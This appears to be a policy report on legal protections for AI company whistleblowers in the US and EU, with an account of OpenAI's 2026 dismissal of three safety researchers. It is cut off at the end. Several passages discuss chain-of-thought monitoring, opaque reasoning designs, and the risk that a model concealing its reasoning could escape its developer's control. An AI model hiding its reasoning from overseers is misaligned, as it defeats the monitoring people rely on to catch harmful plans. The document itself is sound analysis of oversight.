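They could report a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. They could also report what the bill calls an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of people, and the person reporting needs only a reasonable belief.

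The report could go to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. The bill doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court for a jury trial. A worker who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. The bill borrows its burden of proof from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers, and the standards are much the same as SB 53's.

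The aviation law also gives people only 90 days to file a complaint. The bill's time limits are much longer, starting at three years, but they apply to the later court case. An engineer who waited a year after being dismissed might have missed the deadline for the complaint, which is the first step.

Under the federal bill, employers could not remove these rights through a contract or company policy, or make a worker go to arbitration first. SB 53 does not ban required arbitration. But the federal bill gives nobody a right to refuse work or stop a release, and it doesn't require a company to investigate what its staff report.

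### The bill's progress in Congress

Smulison reports in *The Future of AI Regulation* that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House. The Senate version went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups backed it in a letter to the committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill, has described it as stalled in committee.

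Its sponsors then looked for ways around the committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block by objecting. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November, but doesn't name an objector or explain why the attempt failed.

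Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the federal bill's sponsors may have to reintroduce it. The change of majority needn't hurt a bill with support from both parties.

### What its supporters want to change

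In August, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch called the bill the strongest federal proposal but wrote that the proposals before Congress still had three significant gaps. They had drawn up a longer list of changes with Mark Gitau in July. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Federal employees need only report a substantial and specific danger, but under this bill an AI engineer might also have to show that the company handled the danger badly. The company could cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence.

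The bill softens this by protecting people who reasonably believe that such a failure occurred, so an engineer could be wrong and still be protected. But the phrase might lead a court to find that the first warning about a danger wasn't protected, because the company hadn't yet had time to respond badly. Deleting the phrase would solve this. Companies would lose some protection against complaints about dangers they were already handling well, although engineers would have less reason to complain about those.

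Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. As written, it covers only breaches of federal law, although most American rules on frontier models come from the states. They would give workers the right to refuse an order that they reasonably believe would make them break a federal law or a state AI law. This would help an engineer whose manager tells them to falsify a report, but not one who objects to a lawful release.

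The bill also probably wouldn't protect outside evaluators if a developer retaliated against them, because they don't work for the developer. For example, researchers at an independent organisation may test a model under an agreement with the developer and discover that the developer published only the flattering results. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a subsidiary, and Congress later had to amend it.

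Several of the other proposals concern money and immigration:

- Back pay would explicitly include equity. Self-reported figures put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, around half of it in equity, and courts disagree about whether a dismissed worker can recover equity that hasn't vested.
- A court would presume retaliation if the punishment came within 90 days of a report, although the employer could rebut this.
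- Withdrawing a worker's visa sponsorship because of a report would count as retaliation, and the worker could stay in the country while the complaint was pending.
- A company that retaliated could owe up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and managers who did so deliberately could go to prison.

Gitau and colleagues also want courts to be able to keep a worker in their job during a case. The aviation procedure already provides some of this protection, because the Labor Department can order reinstatement once an investigation finds reasonable cause, but the investigation takes time.

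Their most ambitious proposal would protect people who go public after other channels have failed or when a danger is imminent and serious. They acknowledge that such protection would be unprecedented in the United States.

### The case against the bill

Business groups objected to similar wording in SB 53 because researchers can disagree about which risks are substantial. The objection is stronger against the federal bill, which covers every worker and contractor and defines AI very broadly. Its definition includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", although it excludes common products such as word processors. A company that doesn't develop frontier AI could face a complaint from someone who misunderstood routine software.

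Sayidali and colleagues answer that the "substantial and specific" standard has protected federal employees for decades, and courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may report a danger. That record is reassuring, but most of those cases concerned dangers that judges understood better than they understand frontier models.

Companies could also object that the bill has no exception for trade secrets, so an unhappy contractor could take confidential research to any member of Congress. AI companies have already made this argument against other whistleblower laws. But such an exception could easily undo the bill's protection, because much of the evidence about an unreleased model is secret. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, which may leave a company free to punish someone who obtained evidence illegally. An engineer who copied test logs could face a long dispute about whether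 that was lawful.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws. New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and leaves protection from retaliation to the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. That section is unusually strong. It protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may report the conduct to a supervisor or a public body, though they must usually try to alert the employer before going to a public body.

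Section 740 also protects people who refuse to take part in such conduct. An engineer in a New York office who refused to help release a dangerous model could therefore have a claim even if the release was lawful. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers this protection. The engineer would still have to persuade a court that they reasonably believed the model was dangerous.

Illinois's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In both states, staff at AI companies can use protections that apply to every industry and don't depend on a frontier AI law surviving in Congress.

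### Federal bills that would override state laws

Several proposals in Congress would replace state rules on frontier AI with national ones. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would place a three-year restriction on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the act could override the frontier AI laws of all three states. The draft includes its own whistleblower protections.

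Its wording probably wouldn't affect laws such as California's section 1102.5, which protect workers in every industry. It might well affect SB 53's protection for covered employees, because that protection applies only to AI developers. If it did, whether staff gained or lost would depend on how the federal protections compared with SB 53's.

Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and pay for independent audits. It would also create a confidential channel for any member of the public, presumably including employees and contractors, to report a critical safety incident to the Department of Commerce. Its definition of an incident is broader than SB 53's because it includes a loss of control that injures nobody. The department would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the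 public.

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but require developers to maintain whistleblower protections, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the bill would let states keep their own whistleblower laws, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

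Even so, the draft could weaken those laws indirectly. If Congress cancelled the duties that SB 53 imposes on developers, the ban on retaliation would remain, but an engineer could no longer report a breach of those duties. Section 1102.5 also covers federal law, so the engineer could report a breach of any rules Congress put in their place. The effect would depend largely on how strong the new rules were. In Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, critics call the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, while the legal researcher Charlie Bullock calls it "pretty reasonable" but weaker in some key ways.

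The draft also affects how governments could respond to a warning. To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that a catastrophe was imminent. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast notes that any order would expire after 45 days. He also found a clause apparently meant to stop states from halting models, though a drafting error left it without effect. If Congress passed a corrected version, an engineer could still warn California's Attorney General about an imminent disaster, but the state would have little power to act on it.

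After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the new wording would make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

### Who has protection in the European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive dates from 2019, and each member state implements it through national law. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, trainees, volunteers, self-employed contractors, shareholders and directors. It also protects people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, which should include many of the outside evaluators whom the American bill would not cover. The protection extends to colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report.

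A company with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. It must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. National authorities have the same deadlines, but can take six months to give feedback in justified cases. People may go straight to an authority without telling their employer. If they then suffer harm at work, a court presumes it was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. As in the American bill, no contract or arbitration agreement can take these rights away.

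The directive also protects some people who go public, on the conditions that OpenAI repeats in the European appendix to its policy. Someone whose company fails to act on an internal report is protected in going public only if they have also reported to an authority and waited for it to act, or if another condition applies, such as an imminent danger to the public.

The directive's main weakness is that it covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extended it to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. That date appears unchanged. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but it did not propose changing the whistleblower article.

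The AI Act gives staff at frontier developers a good deal to report, because it requires companies to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" from their most capable general-purpose models, including serious harm to public health or safety. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The EU rules could therefore cover Claude models that fall below California's threshold.

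The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions and updates without learning who they are. For the tool's first eight months, someone who used it to report a breach of the AI Act was certain to be protected from retaliation only if the breach also fell under another law that the directive covered. Koch and Ganz advised the office on the tool, so their support for it isn't wholly independent.

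A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties for general-purpose models. Under its safety chapter, developers should promote a healthy risk culture. In the chapter's examples, staff can challenge decisions about risk and say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. The examples also include reminding workers of the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. Because these are only examples, a company could follow the code without doing all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

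The American bill and the laws in New York and Europe compare as follows:

| | Federal bill (not yet law) | New York's general law | EU directive with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover contractors? | Yes | Yes, if they work as individuals | Yes, and their staff |
| Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes | No, though some national laws do |
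| Does it protect refusal to work? | No | Yes, if the work is illegal or dangerous | No |
| Does it protect going public? | No | No | Yes, on narrow conditions |
| Must the company answer a report? | No | No | Yes, within about three months |

### An engineer in San Francisco and one in Dublin

If Congress had passed the bill, the engineer in San Francisco might gain little from it in version A, where the company falsely stated that it had completed a safety test. The false statement may break SB 53, but that is a state law, so the engineer would have to connect the statement to a federal law, such as the rules against misleading investors. This is possible, since the Securities and Exchange Commission has settled cases with two investment advisers over their claims about using AI, according to Legal 500. Otherwise the engineer would do better to rely on California's existing protections.

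The bill would help more in version B, where the company has followed every rule but the engineer thinks the release is reckless. It would protect a pretraining researcher as well as a safety tester, and would cover a warning about criminals using the model to attack hospitals, which SB 53 might exclude. The company would reply that its tests, committee review and safeguards were an appropriate response. A careful engineer would therefore describe the danger, what the company had done about it, and why that wasn't enough.

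An engineer in Dublin could use Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, which goes further than the directive by covering breaches of legal obligations, including those under another country's law. In version A, the engineer could report a suspected breach of SB 53 and be protected in Ireland, while the federal bill wouldn't cover the same report from a colleague in San Francisco. If the false claim also appeared in documents the company gave the AI Office, the engineer could report it to that office as a possible breach of the AI Act.

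In version B, the Dublin engineer could argue that releasing the model with weak safeguards breaches the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The directive makes this argument easier because it also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly breaking it. Even if the argument failed, Irish law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. To be protected when reporting to an outside authority, they must also believe that their allegations are substantially true. An engineer who lost their job could ask a court for temporary relief within 21 days and could win up to five years' pay.

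The AI Office can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. So the Dublin engineer can warn a regulator that has power over a release in Europe. But the office doesn't have to act before the launch, and the engineer's employer could take three months to reply.

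## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who had been urging it to keep its models easy to monitor. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers call this a pretext. Much of the dispute concerns conversations with outside safety groups. Neither OpenAI's reporting policy nor California's whistleblower law protects such conversations.

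### What the three worked on

Korbak was on OpenAI's safety team, and Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. One of the three was a research programme manager, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. Press accounts don't describe any of them as managing staff or helping decide on releases, so they probably had little formal power, although they were well known in their field.

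All three were concerned about the chain of thought, the steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. Safety staff read these steps to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that argued for preserving the ability to check models this way, and Wang was a co-author. OpenAI has since changed its models' design so that they can think for longer before writing each piece of text, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. This seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less for safety staff to read.

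In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared it with Greenblatt. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first. These details come from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

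Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let METR's staff and a Redwood employee work from its offices for six days to study how its models had behaved. METR also hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak raised concerns internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR's report, published in late August, showed how large the attack had been.

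Wang coined the word "pacing" for slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can catch up, according to a letter the three researchers later wrote. The three criticised the industry openly. Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. So OpenAI had tolerated some sharp criticism, at least until then.

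### From a news leak to three dismissals

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating a leak.

OpenAI's security team called in several people, including Wang, Korbak and Balesni, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the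 head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out.

They say OpenAI gave them different reasons:

| | Reason reported by the researcher | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice | Signal wasn't approved, but its use wasn't the only reason |
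| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, and his use of disappearing messages | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and left it in place after she asked to lose it; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes | The access itself wasn't a problem |

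Korbak first wrote that OpenAI had given him no reason besides his communication with METR, and the disappearing messages came up later. The two accounts are compatible because Greenblatt was working for METR during the investigation and Korbak messaged him about it on both Signal and OpenAI's internal chat system.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any with anyone outside OpenAI. In its public statement of 9 October, OpenAI didn't accuse any of them of being the source of the article.

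Wiblin argues that the explanations looked like pretexts because OpenAI gave weak and different reasons in simultaneous meetings. The timing is poor evidence of pretext, though, since a company that had decided to dismiss three people after one investigation might well do so at the same time to keep them from warning each other. The three could also have broken different rules. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled, which is more troubling.

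### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said from the start that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". According to KJZZ, the company later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a note on 9 October, its research leaders said the company had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the note.

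In the same note, OpenAI wrote that it had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns. It said that staff debated safety every day, often very critically, and that it had supported the three researchers' work and willingness to challenge ideas. It promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. A competitor could benefit greatly from learning how Astra works, and safety researchers often need access to such secrets. Anthropic also treats model designs as unusually sensitive. In October it announced that it would give METR staff access much like an employee's and told its own staff to share information with them, but it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI also doesn't appear to dismiss everyone who disagrees with it. By the researchers' count, nearly 400 of its employees signed a petition in July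 for an industry-wide slowdown.

OpenAI's reasons for not being more specific are less convincing. It says it generally keeps employment matters private and doesn't think a public exchange would resolve anything. That may justify withholding details from the public, but not from the people it dismissed. Balesni has invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns. OpenAI might be avoiding this because it has no good answer, because it wants to protect its secrets, or because of legal advice.

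### The letter of 8 October

The three researchers had not commented publicly until 8 October, when they published a letter to members of OpenAI's board, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

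According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers said they had acted within "the working norms of the time" and had consulted board members and senior executives in their dealings with outsiders. This leaves open whether they followed every written rule, since people in a busy organisation often do things that their managers know about but the rules don't allow. If OpenAI allowed such conduct for months and then dismissed three people for it, they could reasonably feel that the company had changed the rules without telling them.

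A research leader had already told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would probably have said this whether or not it meant it. The company's later actions are clearer evidence. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The pilot suggests that OpenAI hadn't abandoned outside evaluation, which the three had feared it would do.

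However, it doesn't help an engineer decide what to say to an evaluator. Anthropic's exclusion of model architectures may frustrate safety researchers, but staff at least know one subject to avoid.

### The response in Congress

As soon as the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams. OpenAI hadn't yet named the researchers or said what information they had allegedly shared, so he could hardly have known whether they were whistleblowers.

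On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions. They wanted answers by 13 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

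The letter also describes an earlier warning, first reported by the New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This suggests that staff could warn executives but had no way to make them act. Constantin's account doesn't link those two employees to the three OpenAI dismissed.

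A letter from members of Congress can't force OpenAI to answer. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so its committees could then subpoena documents if OpenAI's answers don't satisfy them.

### Why talks with METR aren't protected

METR and Redwood are private nonprofits, so they are not among the government bodies that OpenAI's policy counts as outside authorities. They are also not among the recipients that California's general whistleblower law and SB 53 list for protected reports.

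The recipient can therefore matter more than the content:

| What the employee does | OpenAI's policy | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Warns a manager that a new design will hide a model's reasoning | Protected if in good faith | Protected if the employee reasonably suspects a breach of law, or has safety duties and reasonably fears a catastrophe |
| Gives the same warning to the state Attorney General | Protected if in good faith | Protected on the same conditions |
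| Gives the warning to METR during an approved investigation | Allowed within whatever limits OpenAI has set, but not a protected report | Not a protected report |
| Gives the warning to an outside researcher without approval | Possible misconduct if it includes confidential information | Not a protected report |

OpenAI had asked Korbak to talk to METR, so he was doing his job when he did so, not acting as a whistleblower. An employee in that position depends on the company's permission, and can get into trouble over how far it extended. In Korbak's case, the questions include whether he could use Signal and whether he could discuss a model's design to explain its behaviour in the logs. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but it hasn't publicly explained how they applied to questions like these.

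There is a reasonable argument for leaving nonprofits off the list. Regulators are legally required to keep secrets and can act on a report, whereas a nonprofit might publish what it learns or later hire people who work for competitors. But METR had the technical skill to understand the logs, and OpenAI trusted it enough to invite it in. A law could protect staff who talk to evaluators their company has already approved, without letting them send secrets to anyone they like.

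An engineer who knows that the company cut a safety test short faces the same problem. The engineer would be safer telling a manager or the Attorney General before telling METR, even if METR is checking the company's safety claims and would understand the concern much faster.

### What the three would have to show in California

If the three sued under California law, each would first have to identify a protected report. They raised their concerns about opaque designs with the right people inside the company, but many of those concerns may not have involved a breach of law. They could argue that OpenAI was breaking a promise in its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. Korbak could also cite anything he reported about the Hugging Face break-in, since hacking another company's systems may be illegal.

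They could instead argue that they had reported a catastrophic danger. All three probably had the safety duties that SB 53 requires, although a court might look more closely at a programme manager's. They would find it harder to describe the danger. A model that conceals its reasoning could more easily escape its developer's control, but they would need reasonable cause to believe that this design could lead to harm on the scale SB 53 specifies. Balesni had written publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, but a court would want evidence about OpenAI's models.

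Each researcher would then have to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI's leaders knew about their views. Balesni's proposal circulated in August, and OpenAI dismissed him less than two months later. That timing could help him under California's presumption of retaliation. OpenAI would reply that the investigation began with a news leak, not with anything the researchers had said to their managers.

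If they succeeded, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI, which would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Showing that they had broken a rule would not be enough on its own.

A dismissal can easily involve both a real breach and a retaliatory motive. For example, an engineer might send a confidential detail to a friend at a nonprofit, which the company normally punishes with a warning. The engineer's manager, tired of hearing about safety, chooses dismissal instead. The engineer broke the rule, but would still have a job without the safety complaints. If the company had always dismissed people for the same breach, it could win the case even if the manager was glad to see the engineer go.

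This makes OpenAI's treatment of other employees very important. Its security team questioned people besides the three. If some of them had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, the researchers' case would look much stronger. Dismissals of less outspoken employees for similar breaches would make OpenAI's account easier to believe.

OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes could also cause it trouble. Wang describes opening the executive's email as a mistake that she reported within minutes. The company says it had no problem with her access, so it would have to prove that she did something else serious enough to justify firing her.

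The disappearing messages may have contained evidence that would clear the researchers, but their deletion also makes it harder for OpenAI to prove what anyone shared. OpenAI might not need to prove a leak if it could show that it consistently dismissed people for discussing sensitive work on an unapproved app.

If a court accepted Balesni's claim that OpenAI dismissed him for speaking too much to outside safety groups, this would support his criticism of the company. But it could weaken his legal case, since those conversations weren't protected. He would still have to show that his warnings inside OpenAI had contributed to his dismissal.

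### What is still not public

Most of what outsiders know comes from the two sides' statements and press interviews, not from evidence tested in court. OpenAI hasn't published:

- what information it believes the three mishandled, and who received it;
- what the further "breach of trust" was, and whether it involved all three;
- the rules on Signal and on contact with METR that applied at the time;
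- who decided to dismiss them, and what those people knew about their safety concerns;
- how it treated the other employees it questioned.

The researchers have described their concerns and denied leaking, but outsiders can't read their messages with Greenblatt or the authorisation that Balesni says he received. It isn't clear whether any of them made a formal report to OpenAI's Compliance team before the dismissals. They didn't need to, since the company's policy encourages people to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion, but a formal report would have been easier to use in court.

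Understanding AI notes that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it. Employees dismissed for good reason would also have an incentive to say they were fired for their safety work, so outsiders can't learn much from either side's denial.

### The executive dismissed in January

The senior executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. She had warned that it would harm users and that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to a press release by the campaign group Demand Progress, *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male coworker, not for raising these concerns. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different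 employees this week*.

Her seniority presumably made it easier to reach the people planning the launch, but she still lost her job. Junior staff at OpenAI could apparently sometimes reach senior people too. In the October case, Balesni says he took his proposal to an executive and a board member. Being heard gave neither employee lasting protection.

The two cases don't prove that OpenAI punishes dissent at every level. If the executive did discriminate against a coworker, OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss her, whatever her rank. OpenAI also made a specific allegation that she could deny, whereas the three researchers have had to guess at part of the allegations against them.

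The law might also have covered her concern more easily. Weak safeguards against child exploitation could violate existing law, whereas few laws deal with a model that writes down less of its reasoning. But SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger would probably not have helped her, because the harms she described don't fit its definition.

In an earlier case more like the October one, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed this and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says that OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. By his account, OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong. Mowshowitz thinks this made the company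 look worse, and the experience may have taught OpenAI to say less.

### Have colleagues become less willing to speak?

The three wrote in their letter that the way OpenAI announced their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak later told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were afraid both to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. Wang said that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three.

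The dismissed researchers are well placed to know, so their claims about colleagues are plausible. But the claims are secondhand, the colleagues haven't spoken publicly, and the researchers are in a dispute with OpenAI. Some former employees have given similar warnings. One of them, Pamela Mishkin, wrote that staff at any lab could lose their jobs at any moment and should think carefully about what they work on. Her advice was based on her view of the company and wasn't evidence of how current employees had behaved since October.

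Mowshowitz also observed that people still at OpenAI weren't commenting on the case. They may have been frightened, or OpenAI may have told them not to discuss a personnel matter. Many probably didn't know what had happened.

OpenAI says it still encourages vigorous debate and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups. The pilot with METR and Redwood partly supports the second claim, but formal partnerships can continue even if employees become more guarded in what they tell the evaluators.

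Some caution among staff would make sense even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. An engineer who doesn't know which conversations led to three colleagues' dismissals may avoid all conversations of that kind, including permitted ones. The effect could be greatest among staff who deal with outside evaluators, since engineers who work only with colleagues might carry on as before.

Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that compares their willingness to speak before and after October. The company could provide some evidence by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised each month and how many employees worked with outside evaluators. A fall in reports would give the board a good reason to ask staff whether they were afraid to speak, though they might just have had fewer problems to report.

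## Staff letters and public resignations in 2026

OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in a year when AI staff were unusually outspoken. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a joint letter, and in September a resignation at Anthropic made news around the world. Most of these people had no formal say over releases. Their employers changed course on several matters in the same months, though not always because of staff.

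### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control them. Because no company could easily slow down alone while its competitors carried on, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development deliberately.

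The letter's signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down, which made it easier to sign for people who disagreed about the danger. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because having a plan seemed better than panicking in a crisis.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. The programmer Simon Willison reported that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes figures that put the share of staff who had signed by the first evening at about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The headcounts behind these percentages came from LinkedIn and presumably included sales and office staff, so the share among researchers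 was probably higher.

Some of the signers ran the companies, including Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's statement was more guarded than Anthropic's and placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", as quoted in The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

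A petition that the boss also signs is weak evidence that junior staff have influence. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the petition, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Staff were asking the government for something their employers already more or less supported, and Amodei could have held back an Anthropic model on his own.

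The 2024 "right to warn" letter was a harder test for companies than the 2026 letter, because its signers wanted companies to give up some of their power over staff. The 2026 letter included no request for a right to report concerns, refuse work or stop a release.

The letter may still have helped junior staff. Someone who had worried alone could see hundreds of colleagues' names, and executives had taken a public position that employees could quote back to them. But almost a quarter of the first signers stayed anonymous, even though a CEO had signed. They may have feared their employers or just not wanted the attention.

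### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Ghaffary (2026) called him a "rank-and-file staffer" in Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

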